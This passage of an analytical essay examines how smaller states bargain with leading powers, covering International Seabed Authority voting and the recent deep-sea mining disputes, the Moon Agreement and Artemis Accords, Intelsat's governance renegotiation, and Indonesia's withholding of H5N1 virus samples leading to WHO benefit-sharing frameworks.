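Three investor states can block a decision that twelve opponents spread more widely across the chambers cannot. Oxman expected the main industrialised states to control both the consumers' and the investors' chambers.

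Developing states can also block decisions through their chamber, but they need more votes. If the chamber has 18 members, they need ten votes, which is a little easier than finding the 13 opponents needed without chambers. Exporters gained too. Chile, for example, could block a decision with two other members of its chamber.

The rule for approving mining plans favours applicants even more. If the ISA's Legal and Technical Commission recommends a plan, the council must approve it unless two-thirds of those voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. Oxman says three industrialised states in one small chamber could prevent a rejection. Under the Agreement's wording, two would be enough, because a chamber split two against two has no majority for rejection. If the council does nothing, the plan normally takes effect after 60 days.

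As a separate financial safeguard, the five largest contributors to the budget of the International Seabed Authority (ISA) have seats on its finance committee until the ISA can cover its costs from other income. The committee decides by consensus what to recommend on the budget and on rules for sharing benefits, so during that period any of the five can hold up a proposal to distribute revenue.

### Whether the poorer states lost

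The UN General Assembly adopted the Agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions, but some of the states that voted for it were unhappy. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Official Records, Forty-eighth Session, 101st Meeting* (1994), Iran said that an Enterprise without guaranteed production or public funding could hardly compete with other miners. Cuba, which mines nickel and cobalt, complained that the changes had removed protection for producers like itself. Namibia accepted joint ventures but did not want them to become an excuse for delaying the Enterprise.

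India Environment Portal's *A treaty diluted* (1994) concluded that industrialised countries now effectively controlled decisions at the International Seabed Authority (ISA). It quoted Elliot Richardson, a former head of the US delegation, who expected that the United States and any two other industrialised council members could block decisions that might harm them. He also expected the United States to have a decisive voice in how the ISA distributed revenue.

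Other states emphasised what the Agreement preserved. Malaysia was pleased that it had not eroded the principle of common heritage, and Uganda valued that principle because it is landlocked. The ISA would still exist, and companies would still have to set aside a surveyed site for each one they kept.

The Agreement qualified that last right. The company that gave up a site gets the first chance to partner with the Enterprise there. If the Enterprise does not apply to use the site, the company can apply instead, provided that it offers the Enterprise a joint venture. It must wait until 15 years after the ISA reserved the site or the Enterprise began to operate independently, whichever is later. An Enterprise that never becomes independent would at least not lose its sites under this rule.

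Critics are right that the developing states lost most of what made the 1982 text unusual. But much of it had no practical effect, because the Enterprise depended on states and companies that were staying out. Losing the review conference and control over the council was more serious, because those powers would have mattered once mining became profitable, regardless of who paid for the Enterprise.

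In return, they gained members for the Convention, which had 60 parties in late 1993 and now has about 170, including China, Russia, Japan, Britain and the European Union. More than 150 have formally accepted the Agreement. The parties that have not accepted it joined the Convention before 1994, and they still take part in the ISA under the new rules.

The United States signed the Agreement the day after its adoption, but the Senate has never voted on whether to ratify it. Its provisional membership of the ISA ended in 1998. The Agreement guarantees a council seat to the state that had the world's largest economy in 1994, a description chosen to fit the United States, and the seat is still available if it joins.

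Mexico's delegate had warned the United Nations that revising the treaty did not guarantee that the industrialised states would ratify. Mexico voted for the Agreement but refused to sign it until it saw better evidence that they would. Iran pointed out that the Agreement could enter into force with only five developed mining states. The negotiators could have made the main concessions expire unless a longer list of states joined by a fixed date. This would have given the United States more reason to ratify, but one hostile Senate could then have undone the deal for everyone else.

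Russia had a different complaint, and abstained. Oxman reports that it objected to the new terms for early investors because they discriminated in favour of the United States. On paper, companies that had stayed outside the system were to get terms similar to those of the registered pioneers, if their governments certified the same $30 million of spending. The Russian delegate doubted that anyone would keep to this principle, and cited Russia's failed attempt to write equal treatment into the text on the $1 million annual fee. Russia had an interest in the matter, as it was a pioneer itself. Even equal terms have a drawback, because if holdouts get the same deal as those who joined early, fewer will accept the next early offer.

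### The Moon Agreement, where nobody came back

The Moon Agreement needed only five ratifications and entered into force in 1984 with Austria, Chile, the Netherlands, the Philippines and Uruguay as its first parties. The main space powers had little reason to care, because their satellites depended on other treaties and the Moon Agreement created no authority that could make rules without them. As a result, no secretary-general had to call them back to talks before a deadline.

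The treaty has had 17 parties since Saudi Arabia's withdrawal took effect in January 2024. The United States, Russia, China and Japan never signed, while France and India signed but did not ratify.

Governments with mining ambitions wrote their own rules instead. A 2015 US law lets US citizens own, use and sell resources they extract in space, and states that the United States claims no sovereignty over any part of it. Under Luxembourg's 2017 law, space resources can be owned, and companies need government approval for each mission. The United Arab Emirates provided for permits in 2019. Since 2021, Japan has recognised companies' ownership of what they extract under an approved plan.

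In 2020 President Trump ordered American diplomats to object to any attempt to treat the Moon Agreement as customary law. The Artemis Accords followed that October. They are not legally binding, but they commit signatories to practices such as sharing scientific data, helping astronauts in distress and announcing temporary "safety zones" around their operations. The zones are meant to prevent harmful interference, though an operator with a large enough zone could in practice keep others away from a good site. The Accords create no international licensing authority or duty to share revenue.

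More than 60 countries have signed the Artemis Accords, including developing states such as Nigeria and Rwanda. At least nine of the Moon Agreement's 17 parties have also signed, including Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands. These parties have not formally renounced the principle that the Moon is the common heritage of mankind, but they have accepted that extracting its resources need not amount to appropriation. China and Russia remain outside the Accords and are planning their own lunar base.

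The seabed states had kept leverage that the Moon Agreement's parties never acquired. The seabed treaty included rules the absent powers wanted, and an institution was about to start work without those powers. The United States could also offer countries a place in its lunar programme one at a time, and the Moon Agreement's parties had nothing similar to offer.

### Choosing a response

A negotiator facing a walkout has four main options, some of which can be combined.

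| Response | When it makes sense | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Hold firm | The leading state will need the agreement more as time passes | Its allies make their own arrangements, or the coalition loses interest |
| Renegotiate | The absent states want other parts of the deal, and a deadline is near | They accept concessions without committing themselves to join |
| Proceed without the leader | The remaining members can pay for and run the institution | It exists but has nothing to regulate |
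| Contest its legal title | Its companies need lenders, buyers or partners in countries that may refuse recognition | Other governments start to recognise its licences |

Developing states held firm between 1982 and 1989, with mixed results. More ratifications increased the pressure on the industrialised states, but expected mining revenue fell, which reduced what developing states could hope to win. Holding firm would have worked better if they had been able to start mining themselves or attract a major investor.

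Renegotiation made sense by 1990 because the International Seabed Authority could not function properly with the members it had. A government in this position should first work out which terms it could enforce without the absent states. It loses least by giving up the terms it couldn't enforce. It should be much more reluctant to trade away voting rights, since these also determine what happens when circumstances improve.

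States could realistically proceed without the leader only after the other industrialised states had joined. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) has operated without the United States since 1998, whereas the Moon Agreement's parties have had no mining to manage and no space power to help them set up a system for managing it.

Contesting title takes little effort and can accompany any of the other responses. In 1985 the Preparatory Commission declared that it would not recognise claims made outside the Convention. When Russia suggested in 1994 that all states could use the seabed on an equal footing, Indonesia replied for the G77 that mining was lawful only within the Convention and the Agreement. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention* argues that seabed mining is a freedom of the high seas, which a treaty cannot take away from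 a state that never joined. The American permit applications of 2025 and 2026 have made this dispute urgent.

Companies seem to value a title that most governments recognise. Lockheed Martin already held American exploration licences when its British subsidiary obtained a contract from the ISA in 2013, with Britain as its sponsor. This allowed a company from a state outside the treaty to take part in the ISA's system, provided it accepted the ISA's rules.

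## Using and defending a seat at the seabed authority

Lockheed Martin's subsidiary needed Britain because every company that wants a contract from the ISA must have a sponsoring state, a member that vouches for it and then supervises it. Poorer members can sponsor companies too, and they have an advantage in reserved areas, which are surveyed sites set aside for the Enterprise, developing states and the companies those states sponsor.

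### Three Pacific sponsors

In 2008 Nauru and Tonga became the first developing states to sponsor applications for reserved areas. Their contractors, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML), were subsidiaries of Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian company, and now belong to The Metals Company. Kiribati later sponsored Marawa, which was state-owned but relied on The Metals Company's predecessor for money and expertise. Each contract covered about 75,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, nearly the area of Scotland.

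The sponsoring states needed no ships and little money of their own. In return for sponsorship, the companies offered fees, training, jobs and a payment for each ton of nodules. According to press reports in 2022, Tonga would receive $2 a ton, or $6 million a year from a mine lifting 3 million tons annually. That is useful income for so small a country, but a very small share of the metals' value. Tonga could not easily have asked for much more, because a company usually needs only one sponsor and more than a hundred developing states could fill that role. Bahrain, for instance, is now sponsoring an application by Impossible Metals, an American company.

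Most of the money also depended on mining. Kiribati's partnership with The Metals Company ended around the start of 2025 with nothing mined. A government that invests its own money can do worse. Papua New Guinea bought a 15 per cent stake in a mine that Nautilus planned in the country's own waters, and lost about $120 million when the company collapsed in 2019.

### The 2011 advisory opinion

Nauru's main worry was that an accident on the seabed might cost more than the whole country could pay. In 2010, at Nauru's suggestion, the ISA's council asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber what duties a sponsor has and when it is liable. The Chamber gave a unanimous advisory opinion on 1 February 2011:

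- A sponsor must make serious efforts to ensure that its contractor follows the rules, but does not guarantee that it will. Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence.
- It has some duties of its own, such as taking a precautionary approach and making sure that the contractor assesses environmental effects.
- It is liable only if it fails in its duties and the failure causes damage. If it has done all it should, it owes nothing, even if the contractor cannot pay.
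- A contract with the company is not enough. The sponsor needs laws and officials to enforce them.

The Chamber refused to set a lower standard for poor sponsoring states, even though the Convention gives developing states special treatment in many places. It reasoned that companies from rich countries would otherwise set up subsidiaries in states with lighter duties, as shipowners do when they choose a flag, and it warned against sponsoring states "of convenience". It left a little flexibility, since what precaution requires can depend on a state's capabilities.

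The opinion made Nauru's risk manageable, and NORI signed its contract that July. But the opinion also left Nauru's very small administration responsible for supervising a company with far more technical staff. Nauru, Tonga and Kiribati all passed seabed mining laws between 2014 and 2017. Passing a law is the easy part of due diligence, and probably none of the three could detect a breach 4,000 metres down without the contractor's own data.

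Governments still disagree about who controls a contractor like NORI. The Convention requires a company to have its sponsor's nationality or be under the effective control of the sponsor or its nationals. If another state's nationals control the company, that state must sponsor it too. Nauru's law is enough to establish control if control means regulation, but if it means ownership, NORI might need a second sponsor, and the Pacific states would lose much of what they have to sell. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) records some progress on a third approach, which looks at the facts of each relationship, but no agreed definition.

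### Nauru and the two-year rule

In June 2021 Nauru invoked a clause of the 1994 Agreement that nobody had used before. Industrialised states had wanted it so that other members could not prevent mining by never finishing the rules. It works as follows:

1. A member whose company intends to apply for a mining contract asks the council to complete the rules.
2. The council has two years to adopt them.
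3. If it misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" the application, using the Convention, the Agreement and any provisional rules.

The council missed the deadline of 9 July 2023. It can adopt mining rules only by consensus, the pandemic had disrupted meetings, and delegates still disagreed about payments, inspections and environmental limits for an industry that had never operated. Under the clause, the only consequence of missing the deadline was the third step, which required a pending application, and NORI had not filed one. Lawyers disagreed about whether the council could consider an application and then refuse it. Even a provisional approval would have been poor security for a loan, because later rules might have changed the terms.

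The council then aimed to finish in 2025 and missed that date too. The Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) forecasts that the talks will continue into 2027. By contrast, the approaching sixtieth ratification had worked as a deadline in 1993 because it would bring the Convention into force whatever the industrialised states did. Nauru's deadline had no such automatic effect, and it alarmed governments that had previously paid little attention to seabed mining.

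### The coalition for a pause

In June 2022 Palau launched an alliance for a moratorium on deep-sea mining, and Fiji and Samoa joined it. By the end of July 2026, 46 countries supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Hutchins (2026), in *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework... again*, counted 43 the same week. The coalition includes France, Germany and Britain, which are not weak states and which each hold or sponsor exploration contracts.

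Supporters argue that nobody yet knows enough about deep-sea life to permit mining. Some also have more immediate interests to protect. At the July meeting Vanuatu raised the possible effects on tuna fisheries, which matter much more to most Pacific islands than nodules do.

The ISA's decision rules help the coalition with some aims much more than others.

| Aim | What it takes | Whom the rule helps |
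|---|---|---|
| Adopt mining rules | Consensus in the council | Any council member that wants delay |
| Reject a mining plan that the Legal and Technical Commission has recommended | Two-thirds of the council members voting, including a majority in every chamber | The applicant |
| Make the Assembly, in which all members sit, ask whether a proposal before it is lawful | A written request from a quarter of the ISA's members | A large minority |

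The coalition can therefore delay the rules almost indefinitely, but would struggle to stop an application that the Commission supported. The ISA has about 175 members, so 44 signatures would be enough for the third step, and the Assembly would have to postpone its vote until the Chamber replied. But this would not suspend mining rules that the Council had already adopted, since they apply provisionally pending the Assembly's approval.

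Delay leaves the nodules on the seabed, so a later generation can still mine them, but it hurts the sponsors. The Commission's chair told the council in July that many contractors were spending much less than planned and blamed the lack of mining rules. Delay also gives a company a reason to look for permission elsewhere.

### The American route

In March 2025, just before a council meeting ended, The Metals Company announced that its American subsidiary, TMC USA, would apply under the US seabed mining law of 1980. TMC USA did not need Nauru or Tonga to sponsor the application. This gave the company a better alternative to working with the two states and weakened their bargaining position. Both governments revised their agreements with the company later that year.

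The American process has moved quickly since then:

- April 2025: President Trump signs an executive order telling agencies to speed up seabed mining permits, including for areas beyond national jurisdiction.
- July 2025: TMC USA files for two exploration licences, in amended form, with the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).
- January 2026: NOAA merges the reviews for exploration and mining into one, as reported in S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026).
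- March 2026: TMC USA replaces one of its two applications with a combined request to explore and mine the same area.
- May 2026: NOAA certifies the other application, which covers exploration only. Certification means that the application passes to an environmental review.
- August 2026: NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026) announces that the combined application contains all the required information, and opens 60 days of public comment with an online hearing on 13 October.
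- September 2026: Two conservation groups sue NOAA over the certification of an exploration application, apparently the one from May. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), the agency released none of the relevant documents for public review.

The Metals Company expects a decision by mid-December, but this may be certification of the combined application rather than the permit itself. Ocean News' *NOAA Determines TMC USA's Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Full Compliance* describes certification as the next stage, followed by a draft environmental statement and more public comment. NOAA had not announced a decision by early December.

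The United States does not need the ISA's permission to lease seabed in its own waters, because a coastal state has exclusive rights to the minerals of its continental shelf. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that the administration awarded its first exploration leases for seabed minerals there in November 2026, after a private company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre. Environmental groups oppose these leases too.

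### What the ISA did about it

In July 2025 the council ordered an inquiry into contractors that might be breaking their obligations. In January 2026 the Secretary-General wrote to all 21 contractors, asking among other things whether they were acting within the Convention's legal framework. None reported a problem, and NORI and TOML called the request unlawful. The Legal and Technical Commission then singled out two contractors for further questions.

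NORI and TOML asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber in June 2026 to suspend the ISA's inquiry. According to *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026), a press release from the law of the sea tribunal (ITLOS), the judges did not suspend the inquiry in their interim order for NORI, but they unanimously required the ISA to follow due process and explain its questions well enough for NORI to answer them. They also noted that the Convention bars them from reviewing how the ISA uses its discretion, so for now the case concerns only procedure. TOML received a parallel order.

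The Metals Company's *TMC welcomes unanimous decisions* (2026) presents the orders as a victory for the rule of law. The International Seabed Authority's *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* (2026) stresses that they do not prejudge the merits. Both readings are fair, but the practical effect was delay, because the council gave the Commission until the end of its mid-2027 meeting to supply the information.

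The council extended NORI's exploration contract in the same session, along with one German and one Chinese contract. France, Germany and others insisted that the extension did not prejudge the inquiry. Nauru, which 2026 documents call Naoero, welcomed a decision based on established procedure. Greenpeace objected that the American applications used data NORI had collected under its ISA contract, and that only The Metals Company's subsidiaries had the right to explore the area in question.

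If that is right, the extension helped the company in a way that few delegates seem to have discussed. While NORI and TOML hold their contracts, the ISA cannot give the same sites to anyone else, so the company can use the contracts to keep rivals away while it seeks American permission to mine. The council could hardly have refused an extension because of an unfinished inquiry, especially with a court watching its procedure. But it might have attached a condition, such as a ban on using the data in applications outside the ISA.

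Applications made outside the ISA also overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres reserved for the Enterprise. Eden Charles, the Enterprise's interim head, said that if those areas were compromised, Pardo and the others behind the common heritage principle would "be turning in their graves". The African Group, China and Russia were also concerned about the overlap.

The Assembly then discussed whether to ask the Chamber for another advisory opinion. The secretariat had drafted questions on whether the ban on appropriating the seabed is customary law, and how far members must refuse to recognise claims to the seabed or to minerals taken from it. China wanted to ask directly whether a non-member that acts alone breaks international law. Many delegations liked the idea of a request but thought the questions too broad or too hurried, and Singapore complained that the draft had arrived late.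 Malta, which proposed common heritage in 1967, will collect comments before the next session in July 2027, by which time NOAA may well have decided.

Requesting an opinion carries some risk. If the Chamber concluded that members' duties were narrow, buyers and lenders would find it easier to deal with an American licensee. Campaigners from the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition also warned governments not to use the request as an excuse to delay national measures against companies that take part.

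### The value of a licence without recognised title

An American licence can keep other American companies off a site, but it cannot bind a Chinese or Indian contractor. ISA members also have a treaty duty not to recognise rights that anyone acquires outside the treaty's system, though the United States has never accepted that duty.

The licence can still be valuable if the company finds enough partners willing to ignore the dispute. The company's main engineering partner, Allseas, is based in Switzerland, and the company has also worked with a smelter in Japan. Both countries are ISA members and could forbid their companies to take part, or decide that metal from an American-licensed mine has no lawful owner. These powers give other governments more leverage than a protest in Kingston does, although a few industrial states hold most of it, rather than Nauru or Tonga.

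Opponents don't have to win in court to affect an investment. Suppose an investor would accept a return of 10 per cent from a mine with secure title. If there is a chance *p* each year that the mine loses its buyers, insurers or processing plant for good, the return has to rise to *r*, where:

(1 + r)(1 − p) = 1.10

The investor needs a return of 15.8 per cent if the chance is 5 per cent each year, and 22.2 per cent if it is 10 per cent. The standard mine in the MIT model, which returned 18.14 per cent, would therefore go ahead at the lower risk but not at the higher one. That model was probably too optimistic about costs, so a real project may have a smaller margin. But a government that wants the metals for strategic reasons can cover the risk itself with loans or guaranteed purchases, which makes private lenders' doubts much less important.

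A negotiator who contests the title should watch the miner's commercial partners more closely than the licence. If a shipping company, smelter or insurer from a member state signs a contract with the miner and its government does nothing, other governments may also do nothing when their own companies sign.

### Whether pollution duties bind the United States anyway

Many lawyers argue that a state outside the Convention still has to protect the sea, because the duty to do so is also customary law. The 2011 opinion supports them, since the Chamber found that the duty to assess environmental effects is customary as well as treaty law, and saw a trend towards the precautionary approach becoming customary too. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice also found a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment.

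The argument is persuasive, but it supports less than opponents of mining want, because a duty to take care does not prohibit mining. The United States told the council in July that its rules rest on strong environmental and transparency standards, and its law requires an environmental impact statement. An opponent would have to show that the assessment was inadequate or that NOAA had ignored the findings.

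Enforcement is also difficult because no international court can hear the case without American consent. The September lawsuit avoids this problem by relying on the US mining statute and its requirements for public participation. A judge could slow the process by ordering NOAA to publish documents and repeat a step, but that ruling would not decide whether the United States may license mining in the Area.

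### What developing countries have received

Nobody has received a royalty yet, but sponsoring states have received some fees, and contractors have trained people from developing states. In July, the African Group asked for a study of the training's long-term results, including who has benefited and whether it has built lasting institutions.

Members have not agreed on how to share any future income. They could pay each state directly or set up a common heritage fund to support projects. Pew, an American charity, warned that seeking a fund's approval could feel very different from receiving money by right.

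The ISA may not have much money to share. Oceans North, a Canadian conservation group, cited consultants who estimate that South Africa, Indonesia, the Philippines and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could each lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in tax revenue from mines on land. The ISA could not compensate them for such losses and still have a surplus for everyone else. If the estimate is right, some developing countries would be better off without seabed mining, even under rules that favour them.

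The Enterprise has an interim head and a combined budget of $794,500 for 2027 and 2028. The 1982 terms would have given it about $1.5 billion for its first mine. Charles encouraged the African Group to seek a joint venture with it.

Many members make little use of the rights they have. Only 85 states came to the Assembly in July 2026. The finance committee reported that 49 members were at least two years behind with their contributions, and that six of these had never paid anything. A state that far behind can lose its vote.

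## Bargaining over technology that someone owns: Intelsat and influenza vaccines

A communications satellite or a vaccine belongs to whoever made it, unlike an orbital position or a seabed mine site. A state without one has to control something the owner needs or find another supplier. Members of the satellite consortium Intelsat did some of both in the 1960s and 1970s. In 2007 Indonesia withheld samples of a dangerous influenza virus that vaccine makers needed.

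### Why the United States wanted partners

American firms led the world in communications satellites in 1964, but they could earn money from overseas calls only if other countries connected them. Most governments ran their own telephone networks and decided who could build a ground station. European post offices also owned parts of the transatlantic cables, so they could have kept sending calls that way. Foreign partners would also share the cost of the satellites and have less reason to build a rival system.

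The United States therefore offered other countries part-ownership of Intelsat, which some writers now propose as a model for AI. The founding terms are in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member paid a fixed share of an estimated $200 million and had the same share of the votes. The American member was Comsat, a private company set up under a 1962 US law. Comsat also managed the system.

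Comsat held 61 per cent of Intelsat, Western European members 30.5 per cent, and Canada, Australia and Japan 8.5 per cent. Later members reduced these shares proportionally, but together they could hold no more than 17 per cent, so Comsat's share could not fall below 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83).

Comsat could carry ordinary votes alone if enough other members attended. Major decisions, such as satellite designs, budgets, launches and large contracts, needed 12.5 points more than the largest member held. Comsat held 61 at the start, so these decisions needed 73.5. Comsat, Canada, Australia and Japan together had 69.5, so a united Western Europe could block a major decision. For the first satellites, however, most such blocks lasted only 60 days. The required margin then fell to 8.5 points, which was what Canada, Australia and Japan held together, so Comsat could win with their support and without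 Western Europe's.

The contract rules also favoured American firms. Comsat was supposed to spread work among members roughly in proportion to their shares, but only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. By 1972 the United States supplied 52 per cent of Intelsat's capital but received 92 per cent of its spending.

### A renegotiation with a date

The other members had accepted these terms as temporary. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. Members were to aim for a new agreement by 1970. But they faced no penalty for missing that date, and delay suited Comsat because the old terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them.

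Abbott Washburn, an American negotiator, told the COMSAT History Project that the first head of the US delegation had expected to finish the talks in one meeting, but they took 27 months. He recalled that the Japanese and Australian delegations put together a package in 1970 that settled several disputes, and that a "mini-package" resolved the rest in 1971.

The new terms took effect on 12 February 1973. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization*, they needed approval from two-thirds of the existing members, holding two-thirds of the shares. The United States could have blocked them with its 52 per cent of the shares, but it could not have brought a new agreement into force without the approval of most of the smaller members.

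| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US ownership | 61 per cent, falling to about 52 by 1972 | Based on use of the system: about 40 per cent at first, and about a quarter by the mid-1980s |
| US votes | Equal to its ownership | Equal to its ownership, but never more than 40 per cent |
| Major decisions | 12.5 points more than the largest member held | Two-thirds of the votes, from at least four board members, or all but three board members |
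| Management | Comsat | Comsat under contract until 1979, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Smaller members | A joint board seat if their shares added up to 1.5 per cent | Joint seats for regional groups of five or more, and an assembly with one vote per state |

With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could still deny the others a two-thirds majority. But it now needed three other board members to join it in blocking a decision, because the rest could pass one if no more than three members opposed it.

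The date made the United States negotiate, but doesn't explain why it conceded so much. Other members could leave Intelsat with three months' notice and did not have to pay for satellites beyond the original budget. American officials also worried in the late 1960s that European countries would combine their space programmes and build a competing system, especially if Intelsat treated them as junior partners. The United States therefore began to see regional satellites as inevitable and wanted to keep them within Intelsat's rules.

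Smaller countries got a working service from the arrangement. COMSAT (1973) reported that almost 100 countries, territories and possessions leased full-time satellite services, and that callers could reach more than 20 countries without a cable link. By the mid-1980s, Dizard wrote, Intelsat had 110 members and its tariffs favoured smaller countries, although a few industrial states still dominated the weighted votes. Intelsat does much better on the benefits test than the orbit plans, under which most countries have never used their allotments.

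### Symphonie and the European rocket

The 1971 text let members build regional satellites outside Intelsat. Members had to consult Intelsat about technical compatibility and economic harm, but its findings were only recommendations. European governments had wanted this freedom but had no rocket that could put a communications satellite into geostationary orbit.

France and West Germany had started Symphonie, a pair of experimental communications satellites, partly to strengthen Europe's position in the Intelsat talks. In 1968 they asked NASA to launch them. NASA offered to do so for a fee if both sides agreed the satellites were experimental and if any later operational use followed Intelsat's rules. Symphonie's directors took this as a refusal to launch a commercial system.

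The United States tightened its terms for launching regional satellites during the talks. In October 1970 the State Department seemed to promise a launch unless two-thirds of Intelsat's members opposed the satellite. Four months later it required two-thirds to approve. If all 77 members voted, Europe would have needed 26 votes under the first rule and 52 under the second. The United States also said it would treat Intelsat's findings as binding. It had given up making them binding under the treaty, but it could still enforce them on anyone who needed an American rocket.

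Europe's own rocket, Europa II, failed in November 1971, and governments cancelled it in April 1973. The Soviet Union could not launch the Symphonie satellites before 1976. In June 1974 France and West Germany accepted the American conditions, and American rockets launched the two satellites in December 1974 and August 1975.

By then European governments had chosen to build another rocket, Ariane. A conference in Brussels in July 1973 approved it and the creation of the European Space Agency. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* quotes Hubert Curien, who headed the French space agency and later the European one, as crediting Symphonie with helping bring about the decision.

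The American conditions were only one cause. European governments had been trying to build a rocket since the early 1960s, before the United States set its launch policy. Venditti (2019) attributes their earlier failures to a mix of industrial, financial and political demands from member states. France wanted independence from the United States in several fields. Britain had argued for years that American rockets would be cheaper, and the conditions probably made that argument harder to win.

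Having their own supplier was expensive for the European states. In 1971 the European space organisation's council agreed to prefer European launchers if they cost at most 25 per cent more than comparable foreign ones. If the United States refused a launch, the council would pay whatever the European launcher cost. Europe had also spent money on the Europa rocket for about a decade without putting a satellite into orbit.

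Europe's Ariane rocket first flew in December 1979, nearly seven years after the new Intelsat terms took effect, so it cannot have produced them, though the prospect of European satellites may have helped. Ariane later ended the American veto over launches. It launched a satellite for Intelsat in 1983, and by the early 1990s it had most of the world's commercial launch market. Few non-leading states could have followed this route, because the countries that paid for Ariane were rich and already had aerospace firms.

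### Indonesia stops sending samples

Indonesia could not have built a vaccine industry of that size in time for a pandemic, but it had virus samples that vaccine makers needed. By the end of 2007 it had recorded more than 110 human cases of H5N1 bird flu, and about four in five patients had died. Scientists feared the virus would start to spread easily between people.

Since 1952 the World Health Organization (WHO) had run a network that turned samples into vaccines:

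1. A national laboratory sent virus samples to one of a few WHO reference laboratories, free of charge.
2. The reference laboratories studied how the virus was changing and prepared a version suitable for making a vaccine.
3. Companies received this version, also free, and developed their own products from it.
4. Governments bought the vaccine, and those with advance contracts came first.

In 2006 the world could make only about 350 million doses of seasonal flu vaccine a year, for 6.5 billion people. Rich countries would probably have bought most of any pandemic vaccine before Indonesia could order it. Then an Australian company developed an H5N1 vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Under WHO guidance from 2005, laboratories were supposed to get the country of origin's permission before passing samples outside the network. Indonesia complained that the laboratories had not asked for its permission.

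Indonesia's health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped the shipments around the start of 2007. Indonesia argued that it had sovereign rights over viruses found on its territory, as countries do over plants and animals under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity. In February it signed a memorandum with Baxter, an American vaccine maker, which gave it a possible partner outside the WHO system.

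WHO promised to work on better terms, and in March Indonesia agreed to resume sharing, although it sent few samples afterwards. In May 2007 the World Health Assembly, where WHO's members meet, called for new rules on sharing viruses and benefits. Agreement took four more years, but the dispute had led to a formal negotiation within months, which is good evidence that the refusal gave Indonesia leverage.

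### The health-security objection

Critics, especially in the United States, called Indonesia's position "viral sovereignty" and argued that it endangered everyone. Laboratories need recent samples to detect that a virus is becoming more contagious or resistant to drugs. Without them, a company might prepare a vaccine against an outdated strain. A late warning would also hurt the people nearest the outbreak first, and most of them were Indonesian.

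This objection is strong because withholding samples could have been disastrous for both sides, and in the bargaining formula a threat helps only if carrying it out would hurt the other side more. No H5N1 pandemic followed, but that may have been luck. Supporters could reply that the old system also put lives at risk, because poor countries were expected to give prompt warnings with no assurance of vaccine. That is a good reason to demand a contract, but it does not show that withholding samples during an outbreak was a safe way to get one.

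In the 2009 swine flu pandemic, rich countries had first claim on most of the vaccine, as Indonesia had predicted, and donated doses began to reach poorer countries only in January 2010. But the virus was first identified in North America, so Indonesia's samples had no special value for making that vaccine. The leverage a country gains by withholding samples may therefore not last from one outbreak to the next.

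### The 2011 Framework

In May 2011 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which works through binding contracts although it is not a treaty. Laboratories in the network share flu viruses with pandemic potential under standard terms and may not seek patents on the samples. A company outside the network must sign a contract with WHO to get samples.

Makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs must choose at least two commitments from a list:

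- donate at least 10 per cent of their pandemic vaccine to WHO as they produce it;
- reserve at least 10 per cent for WHO at affordable prices;
- donate courses of antiviral drugs, or reserve them at affordable prices;
- license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries, on fair terms or without royalties.

WHO can negotiate a vaccine share of between 5 and 20 per cent. Companies that use the network also pay half of its running costs, which came to $28 million a year under the original estimate. WHO spends most of this money on preparing for a pandemic, including on laboratories and surveillance in developing countries.

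The Framework has changed what companies do. More than a dozen manufacturers have signed, and the money has arrived, but no flu pandemic has tested the vaccine promises. If companies made 4 billion doses in the first year and delivered 10 per cent to WHO, those 400 million doses would be enough to give one dose to about 6 per cent of people outside high-income countries. This would help to protect health workers, but most people would still have to wait.

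Technology has also weakened the bargain. The contracts depend on physical samples, but laboratories can now build a vaccine virus from a genetic sequence sent as a computer file. A company that needs only the sequence may therefore not have to sign a contract.

### The talks on other pathogens

Governments are now trying to extend the bargain beyond flu. WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025 but postponed its annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. States cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex. Under the main text, the target is for participating manufacturers to give WHO access to 20 per cent of their vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic, at least half of it as donations.

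The negotiators missed their first deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals. Under the African proposal, countries would keep control of their samples and raw data, and users would accept binding obligations early. The European Union's proposal would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several ways to get access. Both include contracts, but the EU and other industrialised countries fear that full obligations from the earliest stages would slow research, burden small firms and encourage users to bypass the system.

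Developing countries have mostly stayed united on the need for binding contracts. At the September 2026 round, Indonesia spoke for the Group of Equity, an alliance of mainly developing states. It rejected the EU negotiator's complaint about a "transactional approach" and said there was "nothing unusual" about wanting to know each side's commitments (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Flu may stay under the 2011 Framework, because the draft has a note about excluding influenza viruses, quoted in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026).

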